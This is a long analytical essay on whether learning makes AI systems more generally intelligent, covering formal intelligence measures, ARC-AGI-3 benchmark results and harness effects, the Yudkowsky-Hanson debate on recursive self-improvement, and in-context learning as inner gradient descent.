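In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence by what an agent achieves, but across all environments that a computer could simulate. Their agent is a policy, as in Everitt and colleagues' model. Its score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward for agent π in environment μ, and the definition limits this total to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation. The program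 takes the best action 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise.

The simple program starts with an empty table, so its rank comes from what it will learn. V adds up the rewards of the whole interaction, including those earned after the table fills up. On this measure, an agent therefore doesn't become more intelligent when it learns something during the interaction, because its score included that gain from the beginning.

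One example is a game with two boxes. In one world the left box always contains a reward of 0.1, and in the other the right box always does. Each game lasts ten rounds, and both worlds have the same weight.

| Agent | Left world | Right world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random every round | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Starts left, switches after an empty box | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| The switching agent after a game in the right world, frozen | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
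| The switching agent after the same game, not frozen | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

The switching agent earns 0.9 in the right world entirely through learning. If someone then freezes it, it always chooses the right-hand box. The frozen agent is a new policy with its own score, and on average it does no better than an agent that chooses at random. If nobody freezes it, it starts the next game with the right-hand box and can still switch. Its average therefore stays at 0.95, so it has gained knowledge but no universal intelligence.

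Experience can also produce a policy with a higher score. If the random agent somehow learned to stay with a box that gives a reward and leave one that doesn't, its average would rise from 0.5 to 0.95. That lesson helps in both worlds, while learning that the right-hand box gives a reward helps in only one.

If the agent is the network alone, pretraining makes a language model far more intelligent by this measure, because the trained network is a different policy from the network with random weights and does well in many more environments. If the agent also includes the training program, pretraining only carries out a policy that existed at the start, so the score stays the same. As with self-modification, the answer depends on what counts as part of the system.

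AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment that could have produced its history, has the highest possible score. It learns in any environment, but no experience can raise its score. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

The score also depends on how the worlds are weighted and how many rounds are counted. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the principle behind the weights, Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits the data. If the right world had two thirds of the weight, the frozen agent would score 0.67 instead of 0.5. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns 0.9 per round from the start with one that earns 0.2 per round while it explores for 80 rounds, then 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the first agent has 90 and the explorer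 has 36. The explorer only takes the lead after round 640, so someone who stops counting before then will conclude that the agent that learned more is less intelligent.

### The cost of acquiring a skill

A developer can give a program almost any skill by supplying enough data or enough built-in knowledge. For this reason, the AI researcher François Chollet doesn't count skill as intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Leaving out the averages and weights, each task contributes

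skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

*Priors* are the part of the solution that the system already contains when it starts the task. *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives while learning the task. *Generalisation difficulty* is the part of the solution that the system can't get from either what worked in training or what it contained at the start. Chollet defines all three using the lengths of the shortest possible programs.

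Suppose an AI system learns a card game until its skill is 1, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.8. It starts with priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.7, so its score is 0.8/(0.1 + 0.7) = 1. Now suppose it had first read many books on card games, which raised its priors to 0.6 and reduced the experience it needed to 0.2. Its score would still be 0.8/(0.6 + 0.2) = 1, although it would learn the game from less than a third of the experience. The books would probably also reduce the generalisation difficulty, so the score might even be lower. If the difficulty fell to 0.4, the score would be 0.5.

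Chollet makes an exception for what he calls meta-learning priors, the assumptions and strategies that govern how a system learns. He writes that a test of intelligence should not correct for these, because they are the intelligence it is meant to measure. On this view, a system that learned the rules of whist from the books has gained knowledge, while one that learned how to work out the rules of any game has gained intelligence. But Chollet admits in a footnote that the distinction is subjective, since knowledge makes it easier to acquire skills. His example is the brain's mechanism for navigation, which could count as knowledge about space or as a specialised way of learning about places. This matters for the dispute about learning because a large network could acquire many things that fit both descriptions.

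Chollet also separates the "intelligent system", such as a training algorithm, from the "skill program" it produces, such as a trained network for one game. A released chatbot fits both descriptions. Training produces it, but it can also learn from examples, such as by using three taxi receipts to work out the fare for another trip.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, questions whether efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence. It still treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence, which is enough to make efficient learning worth testing.

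### Better learners or better preparation

Chollet designed the ARC tests to control for priors and experience. In the original version, the test-taker sees about three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The tasks require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting and the idea of an object. Each task is unique, so memorising old tasks shouldn't help.

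Training on similar tasks turned out to be a way around this. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the third version of the test, describes how a model can generate new tasks, solve them, check the solutions and then train on the reasoning that worked. This can cover millions of tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not the developers intended it. As evidence, it cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of numbers without any mention of ARC or colours, but wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches the test's own colour code.

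ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score for a level is a typical human's number of actions divided by the AI's, squared, so an AI that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent. The evaluation stops an AI that has used five times as many actions as the human, which would give a score of 4 per cent. Only actions in the game count. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model can therefore reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

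When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, with 0.50 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, and the standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. Strands Agents, which makes software for AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

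Squaring exaggerates the rise. If a model goes from taking five times as many actions as a person to taking one and a quarter times as many, it needs only a quarter of the experience it did before, but its score rises sixteenfold, from 4 to 64 per cent. The improvement is still large, since a score of 0.50 per cent means that Opus 4.6 left most levels unfinished.

The results may reflect better learning, because the number of actions measures how much experience a player needs in an unfamiliar game, and the private games differ in kind from the published ones. Astra's notes also look like learning, because it wrote down objects, rules and plans in a shorthand it made up for each game.

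But the score doesn't account for anything a model did before the game started. A developer could train a model on thousands of invented games in the same format, and *ARC-AGI-3* warns that this would raise scores without making the model better at anything else. ARC Prize wants its official results to cover only systems without such preparation, but it tests models through their developers' interfaces and doesn't see the training data. In Chollet's terms, the test measures a model's experience but not its priors.

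Part of a score depends on the harness rather than the model. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With the second harness, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. The weights were the same in both cases, so training cannot explain the difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the rise in scores on the standard harness may therefore reflect better note-taking.

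Perception could also affect scores. *Transforming Integer Grids* argues that it matters more than planning in these games. If so, a model could score higher just by reading grids better. *ARC-AGI-3* disagrees, because a harness with hand-designed strategies raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game without changing the grid format. The same harness left the score at 0.0 on another game, so preparation for particular games can evidently be useless for others.

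The newer models probably do learn unfamiliar games of this kind faster, since memorised solutions would not help with the private set. It is much less clear whether they learn other things faster. Someone who learns a new puzzle game quickly after practising a thousand others may be no quicker than before at learning Hungarian. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of the real world.

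### Potential ability

People often judge children by what they could become. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013), in *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom*, apply this idea to machines. A system's potential ability, in the usual sense, depends on how likely it is to gain an ability it doesn't have yet, and how quickly. Its environment and training can speed up this development or spoil it.

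Potential can also mean the highest level a system could ever reach. Learning cannot raise potential in this sense if there is no limit on the experience the system can have. Suppose a network has read a library and could now become an excellent translator with a year of practice. It already had the potential to become one before it read the library, because it could read the library and then practise for a year. Learning can lower this potential, though, if it damages the system in a way that later training cannot repair.

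Learning can still shorten the time a system needs to reach its ceiling. The network that has read the library is one year away from being an excellent translator, while an untrained copy would have to read the library first and then spend that year. This matters for takeoff, which is about speed. A system that could reach a dangerous level of capability by next spring is a different prospect from one that would need a thousand years of training, even if their ceilings are the same.

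### Fluid intelligence and the cognitive core

Psychologists have long made a similar distinction for people. Raymond Cattell divided intelligence into *fluid* intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and *crystallised* intelligence, acquired knowledge and skills. In his theory, people develop crystallised intelligence by using fluid intelligence to learn. Fluid intelligence tends to decline from early adulthood, while vocabulary and general knowledge tend to decline much later. An experienced accountant may therefore be slower than her trainee at a new kind of puzzle but far better at accounting.

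A language model acquires through training whatever fluid intelligence it has while its weights are fixed. A neural network starts with random weights, and it can sometimes solve an unfamiliar problem described in its input only after pretraining. Cattell's distinction, however, describes people, who are born with brains that can already learn a great deal, so their learning mostly adds to crystallised intelligence.

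In 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued that language models rely too much on what they have memorised. He proposed removing much of that knowledge and keeping a "cognitive core", the part that contains the methods of thinking and problem-solving. Such a model would detect when it lacks a fact and look it up. Karpathy suggested that a billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have, might eventually be enough for a good cognitive core.

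If this works, it will show that reasoning and factual knowledge are largely separable. It would not show that learning adds only knowledge, because the core itself would consist of weights learned in training.

General capability may be hard to separate cleanly from knowledge. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate work in a field only if the underlying model knows enough about the field and answers can be checked exactly. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this strange because human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". But human reasoning also depends on knowledge, so this overstates the contrast. A good lawyer who knows no chemistry will reason badly about a chemical plant, and even looking things up requires knowing enough to notice what is missing. A cognitive core would probably have to keep a good deal of general knowledge, and somebody would have to decide what to keep.

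### One scale or many

Most of these measures reduce intelligence to a single number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any such number is arbitrary. They understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Reducing this to a number requires dividing all possible tasks into types and deciding how much each type counts. One way of doing this might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible way gives a very different result. The problem is worse for AI systems because they combine superhuman performance at some tasks with errors that few people would make. A high IQ may go along with other abilities in people, but nobody can assume the same of a machine.

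Chilson and Schwitzgebel also point out that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless it can be measured on a scale. This is a problem for graphs of an intelligence explosion, but less of a problem for the claim that one would be dangerous. An AI system could speed up AI research tenfold even if no single number describes its intelligence.

Learning can count as an improvement even without a single scale of capability. If a system gets better at some tasks and no worse at any other, it has improved however we weight the tasks. If fine-tuning makes it better at maths but worse at poetry, whether it has improved overall depends on how much weight we give each. Wang takes a similar view, and thinks that comparing systems is more basic than measuring them.

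In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang borrows four requirements for a good definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A definition should be similar to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful and simple, though these aims can conflict. Fruitfulness matters most for forecasting AI progress, because a forecaster needs to know whether learning one thing will help a system with the next.

### A test for gains in general capability

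Researchers can test whether learning makes a system more generally capable without agreeing on a definition of intelligence. They can give the versions from before and after a period of learning the same harness, the same amount of computing, and tasks that the learning did not cover. They can then measure how well each version does at its first attempt and how much experience it needs to reach a fixed level of skill. As Chollet recommends, the level has to be the same for both, because a system that stops improving at a low level may reach that level quickly.

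Suppose that a model spends a month learning tax law. The table shows two possible results, with invented numbers.

| Measurement | Before | After, if only better informed | After, if also a better learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax law, first attempt | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Contract law, first attempt | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| Contract law, examples needed to reach 80% | 200 | 150 | 80 |
| New programming language, first attempt | 10% | 10% | 10% |
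| New programming language, examples needed to reach 80% | 400 | 400 | 200 |

The tax results are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to judge general capability. The first attempt at contract law shows that some of the knowledge carries over to a related field. Learning the programming language provides the best evidence, because knowledge of tax law should not help with it. If the model needs only half as many examples to learn the language, it has become better at learning.

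A single new task is not enough to show that training has made a model a faster learner. In the taxi example, the trained model's weight is close to 3. If the price rises to 4 euros per kilometre and the model gets a receipt for 2 kilometres, it needs five steps to come within 10 cents of the new price, while an untrained model that starts at 0 needs eight. If the price falls to 1 euro instead, the trained model needs six steps and the untrained one five. The update rule removes 40 per cent of the remaining error at each step in every case, so the number of steps differs only because the models start at different distances from the new price. A fair test therefore uses many tasks of different kinds, mainly ones on which both versions start from about the same level.

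Tasks that are entirely new to a large model are also hard to find. ARC Prize addresses this by keeping its test games private and making them different in kind from the published ones, and tests in law or programming would need the same precautions. The test also has to run long enough, because an early advantage can fade, as it did for the hyperagents with earlier experience.

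## The argument that learning leaves the learner unchanged

Such tests would be unnecessary if there were a general reason to think that learning leaves the learner unchanged. Yudkowsky has argued since the early 2000s that there is one, and his case for an intelligence explosion partly depends on it.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

An early version of the argument appears in *Levels of organization in general intelligence* (2007), which Yudkowsky wrote in 2002. It has three premises and a conclusion:

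1. A growing system consists of an *improver* and a *content base* that the improver works on.
2. Learning adds to the content base.
3. Additions to the content base do not change the improver.
4. Growth through learning therefore comes from an improver of constant power.

Yudkowsky calls such growth *weakly self-improving*. His examples are evolution working on the genes of our ancestors and human brains working on cultural knowledge. In a *strongly self-improving* process, better content also makes the improver more intelligent. Yudkowsky knows of no strongly self-improving process in nature, but thinks a "seed AI", designed to understand and rewrite itself, could be one.

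Weak self-improvement can still be fast, and strong self-improvement can be slow. Yudkowsky writes that knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, and in 2002 he called the growth of human culture exponential, though by 2006 he would only call it accelerating. By contrast, an AI that programs badly would improve itself so little that its human programmers would do nearly all the work. Yudkowsky argues that one kind of growth is a poor guide to the other.

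Yudkowsky's idea of learning includes more than gathering facts. In 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel listed several kinds of self-modification on a mailing list. In one, which he compared to the human brain, the low-level learning algorithms are fixed, but the system learns and changes its high-level ones. In the others, a brain could add new neurotransmitters or rebuild itself molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky (2002) replied that the first kind seemed to match weak self-improvement, "i.e., learning processes", and the others strong self-improvement. A student who learns how to study is therefore achieving only weak self-improvement, because the improver, the lowest level of her learning, stays constant, and her study methods are part of the content base.

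### The protected level

In 2008 Yudkowsky restated the argument in terms of the object level and the meta level. He compared the brain to an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions in other programs. Scientific discoveries lead to further discoveries, but none of them rewrites the brain, so the interpreter is "protected". The same holds for most of evolution. A cat is far more complicated than the process of mutation, recombination and reproduction that produced it, but cats don't change how that process works. Yudkowsky illustrated the argument with someone who jumps from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near even better ones. She reaches better and better islands without any change to her legs.

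He allows for exceptions. Evolution produced sexual reproduction, which changed how evolution works, and human thought produced science, which changes how people think. In his view, each began an epoch in which everything went faster. But he thinks science has only a shallow effect on the brain. Working out Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, didn't make its discoverer always reason by it.

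Yudkowsky's example of a program that works on itself is an optimising compiler, which translates source code into fast machine instructions. Like Yampolskiy's optimiser, it soon stops getting faster. The second time it compiles its own code, it produces the same program as the first, because it applies the same optimisations.

Yudkowsky also considers a compiler that normally runs out of time before it has tried every trick. If its first attempt makes it 20 per cent faster, it can then search 1.2 times as much in the same time, so its second attempt raises the gain to 1.2 × 20 = 24 per cent. The third raises it to 1.24 × 20 = 24.8 per cent, and the gains level off at 25 per cent, since 1.25 × 20 = 25. Each round passes only speed on to the next. Learning can pass on more, because a learner may pick up new tricks. Yudkowsky's critics dispute whether those tricks change the learner.

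### Learned ways of thinking

Eric Baum, the computer scientist who wrote *What Is Thought?*, said on a mailing list in 2006 that he saw no real distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. Yudkowsky (2006) quoted and answered his objections there. Baum's main example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want, which apes have only weakly, if at all. He thinks it is a complex program that people built on top of what evolution gave them and passed on through language, for instance in bedtime stories. He also cites the axiomatic method, in which mathematicians derive results from a few stated assumptions. If Baum is right, culture improves how people think as well as giving them more to think about.

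Numerals are a simpler example. A ten-year-old can multiply 38 by 47 on paper and get 1,786. Most adults would not know how to multiply XXXVIII by XLVII without converting the numbers first. The child's brain is no better than a Roman's, but she can do calculations that he would have found very hard, and some discoveries depend on such calculations.

Baum also doubts that the improver needs to change. The top level of an intelligent system might be as simple as an auctioneer who picks the highest bid and knows nothing about the goods. Improving the bidders could then make the system as intelligent as any change to the auctioneer would. Yudkowsky answers that this has little to do with self-improvement, because an AI could use its entire intelligence to improve itself, whichever level contributed most to that intelligence.

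That answer weakens his own argument. If a system with a fixed top level can still improve itself strongly, then finding a part that never changes isn't enough. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008 about an AI that rewrites itself down to the machine code. The machine code, and later the laws of physics, would stay fixed, but they wouldn't do the optimising. So a fixed part matters only if it produces most of the improvement.

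Yudkowsky also argues, in reply to Baum, that learning leaves the basic design of the human brain unchanged. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and people cannot raise that to 200 million, or make their brains a hundred times as large, by thinking. Evolution also designed what Yudkowsky calls the brain's firmware, its built-in ways of processing information, and he expects equally large improvements to be possible there. He compares what people teach each other to instructions for pulling levers on a machine that nobody taught them to build. "Try to falsify your theories" may help a person think, but carving it into a rock has no effect on the rock. Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to communicate with symbols, picked up parts of the human way of thinking, but not enough to go to college.

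The point about hardware is correct, but it shows only that learning can't make certain improvements. The improvements it can make might still be very large. Kanzi's case shows that human culture does little without a human brain. But a human brain may not be enough on its own, since Yudkowsky himself says that a child who grew up in isolation might not be much more capable than a chimpanzee.

| | Without human culture | With human culture |
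|---|---|---|
| Ape's brain | Simple tools | Some use of symbols (Kanzi) |
| Human brain | Perhaps little more than a chimpanzee | Science and technology |

Only the two together produce science, so we can't say which contributes more, just as we can't say whether a field's length or its width contributes more to its area.

Yudkowsky answers the case of the isolated child with an analogy to a person who grew up in total darkness. That person would be blind, but that doesn't mean light contains the program for seeing. The brain evolved to develop in the presence of light, and perhaps it also evolved to develop in the presence of other people. This is plausible for language and much of theory of mind, but less so for the axiomatic method, which people did without for nearly all of their history. Yudkowsky accepts that much of our mental "software" may be cultural, though he thinks the real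 power is in the firmware.

### Tools and accumulated knowledge

Hanson objects to the special status that Yudkowsky gives to changes in the mind. In a November 2008 piece that opens their collected debate, Hanson points out that some tools help people improve other tools, and that these improvements can form loops. Better steel makes better lathes, for instance, and better lathes make better machinery for steelworks. He asks why such loops shouldn't count as recursive, and why anyone would reserve the word for changes to mental architecture. In his view, many great innovations widened the range of things people could deliberately change, although the rate of growth itself has rarely risen.

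Yudkowsky replied that little of the gain from most tools goes into making better tools. Meaning to be generous, he estimated that a computer gives its user a 10 per cent advantage. Hanson thought this far too low, even for people who design computer tools. Yudkowsky wrote that it would be different if every click of a computer mouse raised the user's IQ by a point. His reply makes the difference one of degree rather than kind. If it matters how much of each gain feeds back into further gains, then learned knowledge can also count if enough of it feeds back.

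In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008), Hanson also checked Yudkowsky's view against history. He argued that if changes to the meta level cause the great jumps in the history of life, the jumps should have come when those changes did, but apparently they didn't. Writing gave people a new way to keep and develop ideas, while farming mostly gave them more food, yet growth sped up more clearly with farming. A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that a deep change takes a long time to have visible effects, and that for many centuries hardly anyone could write. That may be true, but a theory that allows for delays of unknown length is hard to test.

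EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, is a difficult case for anyone who thinks only the meta level matters. It used rules of thumb such as "investigate extreme cases", and it could apply these rules to the rules themselves, which produced "investigate cases close to extremes". EURISKO designed fleets for the war game Traveller and became champion without having played a human before. It could change any of its rules, including the rules for changing rules, but it still ran out of useful changes, even though Lenat stepped in to remove bad ones.

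Yudkowsky's explanation is that EURISKO lacked insight and started far below the human level. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge. He spent the following decades on CYC, a database into which his staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand. He planned for CYC to eventually have enough knowledge to read, ask questions and learn by itself. Lenat (1995) believed the project was approaching this point, but CYC never became a general learner. In *I Heart CYC* (2008), Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible. He added that if architecture matters less than people think, a better architecture is less likely to cause a sudden takeoff.

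Hanson expected AI systems to be able to use CYC's tidy database well before they could use ordinary human writing. Language models instead learned from ordinary text. This counts against entering knowledge by hand, but it fits Lenat's more general idea that a system learns slowly when it knows little. It doesn't show that architecture is unimportant, since the transformer was a new architecture.

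### Where the improver ends

The dispute so far rests on the assumption that one can tell the improver from the content base. There is reason to doubt this if, as Wang holds, the boundary between object level and meta level depends on a system's design. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, which sets out his approach, describes AI systems that solve problems by reasoning and learn when they have no problem to solve. In such a system, one could call reasoning the object level and learning the meta level. In NARS, however, learning and reasoning are two descriptions of the same process. When NARS draws a conclusion while working on a problem, its memory changes, so it also learns. It has no separate learning component that could be called the improver.

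*NARS as an AGI* describes the system's grammar, inference rules and control mechanisms as built in, so NARS does have a fixed part. One can therefore divide NARS the way Yudkowsky divides a growing system, but only because Wang chose to fix those parts. Wang doesn't think the fixed part limits how capable such a system can become, since he expects its ability to keep rising.

### Whether a fixed learner has a limit

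Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asks whether there is a level of learning ability at which a program can keep improving itself without limit. He calls this "universality", after the property that lets any general-purpose computer run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. A universal learner might be slow, but it could understand anything that another universal learner could. If people have reached this level, a better kind of learner could only reach the same understanding faster.

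Hall considers several arguments against universality. Animals learn, but chimpanzees would never build a chimpanzee-level AI. Self-improving programs such as EURISKO have all stopped improving early. Every learner also needs an *inductive bias*, a set of assumptions about which patterns to expect. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, while a weak one makes it too slow for hard problems.

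Hall's best argument on the other side is the example of science. A single researcher may cling to one set of assumptions for life, but a scientific community contains many people with different assumptions, and eventually someone's assumptions fit the facts. For example, geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's idea that continents move, but later adopted it. Hall concludes that the scientific community is a universal learner, and that the average individual may fall just short of being one. The evidence for this is thin. Science has run for a few centuries without reaching an obvious limit, but we would expect the same if the limit were far away.

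The difference between an ape's brain and ours is small, but it had enormous effects. Yudkowsky infers that further changes to the brain's design could also have enormous effects. Hall instead infers that our ancestors crossed a threshold, and that learners past it differ only in speed and capacity. We know of only one such difference, and it is consistent with both views.

Even if Hall is right, AI could improve quickly or slowly. He calculates that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software could run a thousand times as fast on hardware of the same price. It could read a book in a second and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks, although it would still be the same learner. But a universal learner could take thousands of years to make meaningful progress. Hall expected a fairly slow takeoff, because unlimited self-improvement would first require a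 community of AIs that work at the level of research scientists.

### The premise that carries the argument

The argument's weak point is the claim that new content does not change the improver. This is roughly true if "the improver" means only the brain, since studying algebra has never changed the basic rules by which neurons adapt. But people make scientific discoveries using numerals, writing and the experimental method as well as their brains, and most of these have improved enormously. If "the improver" means everything people use to make discoveries, then learning clearly does change it.

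The argument therefore works only if the part of the system that learning doesn't change produces nearly all of the improvement. Whether it does depends on how much learned methods add, so the answer may differ between systems.

Human history is a difficult case for this argument. People have gone from stone tools to computers with much the same brains, so a fixed learner evidently didn't keep growth low. Yudkowsky is still right that nobody can extrapolate from this growth to an AI that redesigns itself, because human brains did not improve and we don't know what would have happened if they had. But this history doesn't support the idea that learning only adds knowledge while gains in ability come from something else.

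### What would have to be true of neural networks

In a neural network, the weights correspond to the content base and the learning engine to the improver. When a critic pointed out in 2008 that learning rewires the brain, Yudkowsky replied that by constant brains he meant constant rules for rewiring, not constant connections. A network's update rule corresponds to those rewiring rules, so weight changes during training are not by themselves an objection to his argument.

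The argument applies only if training leaves the learning engine unchanged, which it normally does. The learning engine must also produce nearly all of the improvement, so that the weights hold knowledge and skills but hardly any methods of learning. The taxi model meets this second condition because its weight has no effect on how it learns.

A pretrained language model probably doesn't meet this condition, because its ability to learn from examples in its input comes from its trained weights. For the same reason, the comparison with apes is weak evidence about networks. Teaching cannot give an ape the machine that Yudkowsky describes, but pretraining builds much of that machine and also teaches the network which levers to pull.

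A defender of the argument could reply that pretraining corresponds to evolution, so the comparison with human learning should start once the model is finished. On this view, the closest match to human history is a released model with frozen weights. The weights are its protected level, and its notes, tools and documents are its culture. But this culture can also make the system better at improving itself, as the hyperagents' notes and tools did, at least for a while.

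The argument could hold for some stages of training but not others. Pretraining might teach a network how to learn from examples in general, while a later month of training on tax law might teach it only tax law. To test this, researchers would have to measure how quickly networks learn new things before and after each stage.

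## Learning that makes later learning faster or slower

After pretraining, a network can calculate the fare for a new taxi ride from three receipts in its input, which it could not do with random weights. Its update rule has not changed, so pretraining has built a second learner inside the network. Researchers have worked out how such a learner operates in small cases.

### The learner inside the network

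Pretraining favours such a learner because most text repeats its own patterns. A page may introduce an invented name in its first line and use it again in its tenth. A network that ignores the first line will predict the name badly in the tenth, so gradient descent adjusts the weights to make more use of earlier text. The next page has a different name, so a procedure such as "find the last place where this word occurred and copy what came next" helps there, while storing the first name does not. Over billions of pages, gradient descent builds up procedures that also work on material the network has never seen.

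OpenAI's GPT-3 made this ability widely known in 2020. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues note in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) that GPT-3 scored 10 to 15 points higher on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, when its input contained a few solved examples.

A network can also learn a more powerful procedure than copying. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved that a single attention layer can compute exactly the result of one step of gradient descent. The taxi receipts (2, 4 and 7 kilometres for 6, 12 and 21 euros) illustrate such a step, again with a new ride of 5 kilometres. Suppose gradient descent starts from a weight of 0 and uses the average loss over the three receipts, with a learning rate of 0.04. One step moves the weight to 0.04 × (2 × 6 + 4 × 12 + 7 × 21)/3 = 2.76, which gives a fare of 5 × 2.76 = 13.80 euros.

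An attention layer can get the same result without changing any weights. It multiplies the new distance by the distance on each receipt, uses the product to set how much that receipt's fare counts, and adds up the contributions.

| Receipt | Fare | Product of the two distances | Contribution (fare × product × 0.04/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 6 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 4 km | 12 | 20 | 3.20 |
| 7 km | 21 | 35 | 9.80 |
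| Total | | | 13.80 |

On each receipt, the layer can also subtract the part of the fare it has already accounted for, which leaves 0.48, 0.96 and 1.68 euros. A second layer then does the same calculation on these remainders and raises the answer to 14.90 euros. Each further layer brings the answer closer to 15.

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them, so von Oswald and colleagues trained small networks on simple prediction problems. Each problem had its own randomly chosen rule, so none came up twice. A trained one-layer network made almost exactly the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched the ones in the proof. Networks with more layers did better than plain gradient descent because they had also learned to adjust the data in a way that speeds up gradient descent.

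Engineers choose the learning rate of the outer update rule, but the network learns the inner rate of 0.04 during training. Von Oswald and colleagues observed that training settles on the inner rate that reduces the error most in the available number of steps. So the weights of these networks contain both a learning procedure and a setting for how fast it learns.

That setting suits only problems like those in training. If the receipts were for 20, 40 and 70 kilometres, the layer in the example would predict a fare of 13,800 euros for a 50-kilometre ride, because a learning rate of 0.04 is far too high for such large numbers. A chatbot would not make this particular mistake, since standard networks rescale the numbers that pass through them, but any learner produced by training will reflect the problems it was trained on.

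Nobody knows how much of in-context learning in large language models works this way. Von Oswald and colleagues simplified the attention mechanism and wrote that they expected to explain only a limited part of a complex process. In a rival account published in 2022, Xie and colleagues describe in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the model uses the examples to infer which of many familiar tasks it is facing. On that account, the inner learner mostly recognises tasks, whereas inner gradient descent could fit unfamiliar rules.

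The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that today's models can do more than recognise tasks. GPT-6 Astra may have recognised familiar elements in the private games, but it had to work out how they fitted together. The inner learner can only build on what is still in its input, so it is partly limited by memory. This helps explain why Astra's score depended so much on the harness.

### What pretraining is worth in data

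Pretraining can also help when developers train a network further with the original update rule. Hernandez and colleagues measured how much. They trained transformers of many sizes to predict code in Python, a programming language. Some started from random weights, while others had first learned to predict ordinary text. The *effective data transferred*, D_T, is the extra Python that a network starting from scratch would need in order to do as well as the pretrained one. They found that

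D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β,

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of weights, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions. For transfer from text to Python, k is about 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. The formula only works when Python is scarce, meaning that the network gets no more than a tenth of the amount that would bring it close to its best performance.

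For a network with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, D_T is 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 142 million characters. The table compares this with two other cases.

| Weights | Python for fine-tuning (D_F) | Effective data transferred (D_T) | D_T/D_F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 300,000 characters | 142 million | 475 |
| 40 million | 3 million characters | 215 million | 72 |
| 400 million | 300,000 characters | 342 million | 1,140 |

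In the first case, the formula gives a ratio of 475, but Hernandez and colleagues' chart of their runs shows about 1,000, so the formula can be wrong by a factor of about two.

Much of the benefit could be a head start, since Python code contains English words in its comments and names. If the benefit were only a head start, it would be worth the same amount of Python however much fine-tuning followed, and α would be zero. In the first two rows, the network's total effective data (D_T + D_F) rises from about 143 to 218 million characters, although it received only 2.7 million more characters of Python. A network trained on Python alone would have needed about 76 million more characters to make the same progress from the same level. By this calculation, the pretrained network learned about 28 times as much from each new character.

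That is close to the fair test described earlier, in which both versions start from the same level of skill. It suggests that pretraining on text gave the network a head start in Python and also made it better at learning the language. The factor of 28 is a rough estimate from a fitted curve, and it is not evidence about subjects less closely related to text. A network that knows English may simply learn more from the comments in each new program.

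The ordinary text might already have contained some Python. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by adding Python amounting to 0.3 per cent of the text, about enough to explain how well the larger networks did before fine-tuning. If stray Python had been the explanation, the effective data should have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, so they concluded that most of the benefit came from the text.

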